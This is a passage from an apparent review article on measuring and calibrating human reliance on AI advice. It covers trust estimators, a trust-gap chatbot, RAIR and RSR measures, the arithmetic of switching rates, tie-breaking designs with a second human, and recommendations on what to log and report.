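With *r* = 0.2 and a starting value of 0, two right answers raise the estimate to 0.36, and a wrong one then lowers it to about 0.09. On new sessions, the five methods' estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.25 to 0.51. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting low or high trust. If 20 of 100 moments were low-trust, a detector that flagged 20 moments and got 10 of them right would score 0.5. It would miss 10 moments that called for an explanation and trigger 10 unnecessary explanations. At least four of the methods also require knowing whether earlier advice was right, so they would not work where this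 is only known much later.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot with a different live target:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

If the gap is too large in either direction, the program warns the user and sends the language model an extra prompt. Whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers accounts for about 85% of the trust estimate, and ratings account for the rest. A user who carefully checks ten good answers and accepts them all will therefore get a very high trust estimate.

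The trustworthiness estimate comes from a human observer, who marks events as positive or negative and rates their severity. Under the paper's formulas, one negative event on its own gives a trustworthiness of 34.7% at the lowest severity and 27.5% at the highest, so the observer's rating of a problem's severity has only a modest effect.

Ding and colleagues ran 15 sessions with 144 logged steps, on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The program tracked the gap as they intended, but they found three faults in how it responded:

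- Its estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task.
- Stricter thresholds for risky situations did not make it respond to risk as planned.
- It responded to over-trust with explanations, although corrections had narrowed the gap in all six cases where they occurred.

They attribute the first two faults to comparing two estimated numbers, and recommend working from the underlying evidence instead. Because both numbers are estimates, a narrower gap between them would not establish that people were making better decisions.

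### What has to wait for the right answer

Some measures of reliance are available as soon as the user decides. Others depend on an answer that may take months to arrive.

| Quantity | What the system must record | When it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Advice and final decision | Immediately |
| Switch fraction | First decision, advice and final decision | Immediately |
| Reported trust | The user's rating | When the user answers |
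| Final accuracy | Final decision and right answer | When the right answer arrives |
| RAIR and RSR | First decision, advice, final decision and right answer | When the right answer arrives |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | The same, for many similar cases | After enough right answers have arrived |

In the experiments on trust, everyone learned the right answer immediately, which Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge is unrealistic for most settings. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes calculating reliance measures from a system's logs. If right answers are slow or expensive to obtain, Lee suggests checking a sample of cases, or using proxies such as how often people disagree with the AI or refer a case to someone else.

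Sampling is the sounder option because it measures the missing quantity directly. Suppose experts review 200 randomly chosen disagreements and find that the AI was right in 150 and the user in 50. If RAIR is about 50% and RSR about 70%, the margins of error are roughly 8 and 13 percentage points. This is precise enough for a periodic review of the system, but it doesn't help an assistant decide how to handle the current case. Proxies are available immediately but ambiguous. Fewer disagreements might mean users have learned from the AI, or that they have picked up its mistakes.

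An assistant could also use its own confidence to estimate whether its advice is right, but it would have to take the disagreement into account. Suppose a calibrated AI is 80% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and the user is right 60% of the time and makes unrelated errors. If they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is:

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

If the user is right 80% of the time, the chance is only 50%. An assistant that assumed 80% in both cases would push skilled users too hard.

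Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar rule in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They used records from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a language model. Whenever a worker and the model disagreed, the rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question.

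With GPT-4o, the rule followed the model in 92% of disagreements, while the workers had followed it in 70%. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.7%, just below the model's 88.4%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers gained from reading the model's response and judging its reasoning. The rule also relied on information that a real assistant would lack, because the researchers calculated the model's accuracy on each question by checking up to 50 attempts against the right answer.

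### Why more switching can help or harm

Without right answers, a designer might be tempted to steer by how often people switch. Kong and colleagues define the switching rate as the share of all cases in which the final decision differs from the first. (The switch fraction counts only cases of disagreement.) For yes-or-no decisions, the switching rate follows an exact identity:

switching rate = accuracy alone + accuracy with advice − 2 × share of cases right both times

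When someone changes a yes-or-no answer, exactly one of their two answers is right. Accuracy alone, minus the share right both times, is the share of cases changed from right to wrong. Accuracy with advice, minus the share right both times, is the share changed from wrong to right. The switching rate adds these two shares, but the benefit of the advice is the difference between them:

change in accuracy = share changed to right − share changed to wrong

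Kong and colleagues say the switching rate measures behaviour, not welfare. Lee recommends logging the two kinds of change separately.

Suppose a person working alone gets 65 of 100 cases right and disagrees with the AI on 40. A new design makes them switch to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements instead of 20%, whether the advice is right or wrong. The table shows the result with a strong AI, which is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, and a weak one, which is right in 15.

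| AI | Switching rate | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Right both times | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, old design | 8% | 6 | 2 | 63 | 69% |
| Strong, new design | 24% | 18 | 6 | 59 | 77% |
| Weak, old design | 8% | 3 | 5 | 60 | 63% |
| Weak, new design | 24% | 9 | 15 | 50 | 59% |

The same increase in switching raises accuracy by eight points with the strong AI and lowers it by four with the weak one, even though a log of switches would look the same in both cases.

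Switching does set a limit on how much the advice can have mattered. Accuracy cannot change by more than the switching rate, so if users change 3% of their answers, the advice cannot have raised their accuracy by more than three points over their first decisions. A designer can work this out without knowing any right answers. (With more than two options, people can also move from one wrong answer to another, so the switching rate can be higher than the identity gives.)

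The model also shows why aiming for a fixed level of trust can be a mistake. Kong and colleagues use "trust" for the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. Suppose a person is right 76.0% of the time alone, an AI is right 72.3% of the time, and the person already knows 90% of the AI's evidence. If the person treats all of that evidence as new, the model predicts that they will be right 75.8% of the time when they give it full weight and 76.1% when they give it half, a tiny difference in favor of less trust. On ChatBench, where the evidence overlapped much less, workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the ideal weight, and with GPT-4o they would have done better by trusting it more.

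### Deciding separately and breaking ties

The method that Berger and colleagues proposed, in which a second person breaks the tie when a person and an AI disagree, needs no live target because nobody sees any advice. If *h* is the accuracy of each person, *a* is the accuracy of the AI and all errors are independent, then:

accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, the final answer is right 82.6% of the time. A single person who sees the AI's advice would be right about 75.4% of the time, given the average RAIR of 34% and RSR of 80% from the ten datasets.

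The real gains were smaller. Berger and colleagues simulated the method with about 41,800 recorded decisions by 1,229 people. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of people who received advice.

| Task | Cases | AI accuracy | Gain in points (95% interval) | People per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 319 | 87% | 6.6 (3.0 to 10.3) | 1.49 |
| Re-arrest | 1,983 | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 1.38 |
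| Skin cancer, smaller set | 24 | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 1.42 |
| Skin cancer, larger set | 196 | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 1.33 |
| News headlines | 40 | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 1.48 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 504 | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 1.20 |
| Tone of book reviews | 50 | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 1.22 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 504 | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 1.25 |
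| Tone of beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 1.30 |

The method did better on all ten, but four of the intervals include zero. The overall gain of about 4.5 points depends heavily on the re-arrest predictions, which make up more than half of the cases. The unweighted average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. The method also used more human effort than the comparison, in which people who received advice worked alone.

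Berger and colleagues also compared the method with advice that came with explanations. The method was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. However, in three of the 11, people had seen explanations without the AI's verdict, so they had no advice to follow. The three comparisons in which the method was less accurate all used the hotel reviews, where people working alone did little better than guessing. On those reviews, people who saw the AI's verdict and a statement of its accuracy scored six points higher than the method.

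For the four datasets that lack first decisions, a control group shows how often people would have disagreed with the AI without its advice. Suppose 60% of the control group disagree with the AI about a review, but only 40% of the people who see the advice do. The advice has reduced disagreement by 20 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 20 ÷ 60, or 33%.

This lets researchers estimate RAIR and RSR without a first decision, but the estimates for single cases are rough. Only five people in each group judged each hotel review, so one person's answer could change the estimate a lot. If people seemed to move away from the AI, the researchers set the acceptance rate to zero. This tends to raise the average, because it removes downward chance errors but keeps some upward ones. They also used zero when the whole control group agreed with the AI, which tends to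 lower the average. These choices affect the explanation of why the method works, but not its measured accuracy.

The method was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. On those figures, it would be the worse choice if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. It also did slightly worse than people with AI advice when the second person, who breaks ties, was among the least accurate third. Most cases do not need a second opinion, so organisations could reserve their best people for breaking ties.

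The same research group examined shared mistakes in an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). They compared the method with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The method was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But they calculated that it cannot beat both the AI and the majority vote if people and the AI make nearly identical decisions. It also accepts any answer on which the first person and the AI agree, so nobody rechecks the errors they share. In both papers, the people whose judgments broke ties did not know they were breaking them. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might decide differently.

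### What to log and report for each target

According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews find that researchers still disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use. Designers therefore need to record enough data for others to recalculate their results. The table lists the minimum data to record for each target.

| Target | Log at each decision | Obtain later | Report |
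|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Rating, first decision, advice, final decision and any intervention | Right answers for a random sample | RAIR, RSR and accuracy across all cases, as well as those that triggered an intervention |
| Gap between trust and trustworthiness | Every input to both estimates, and any intervention | The AI's accuracy on the same kind of case | Both estimates separately, and accuracy with and without interventions |
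| Adherence | Advice and final decision | Right answers for a random sample | Shares of right advice followed and wrong advice overridden |
| Switching | First decision, advice and final decision | Right answers for a sample of disagreements | Changes to right answers and changes to wrong ones |
| RAIR and RSR | First decision, advice and final decision | Right answers for a sample of disagreements | Both rates, the number of cases behind each and the rule for missing rates |
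| Final accuracy | First decision, advice and final decision | Right answers for a random sample | Accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together |
| Separate judgments | Each judgment, and whether a tie-breaker was needed | Right answers, including for a sample of agreements | Accuracy, people per case and the number of shared errors |

An adaptive assistant should also skip some of its interventions at random and log each skip. If it withholds one in five of the explanations that low trust would normally trigger, the designer can compare decisions at the same level of trust with and without an explanation, without having to compare different people's low-trust moments. To learn whether the explanations also affect later decisions, the designer would need a separate group of users who never receive them.
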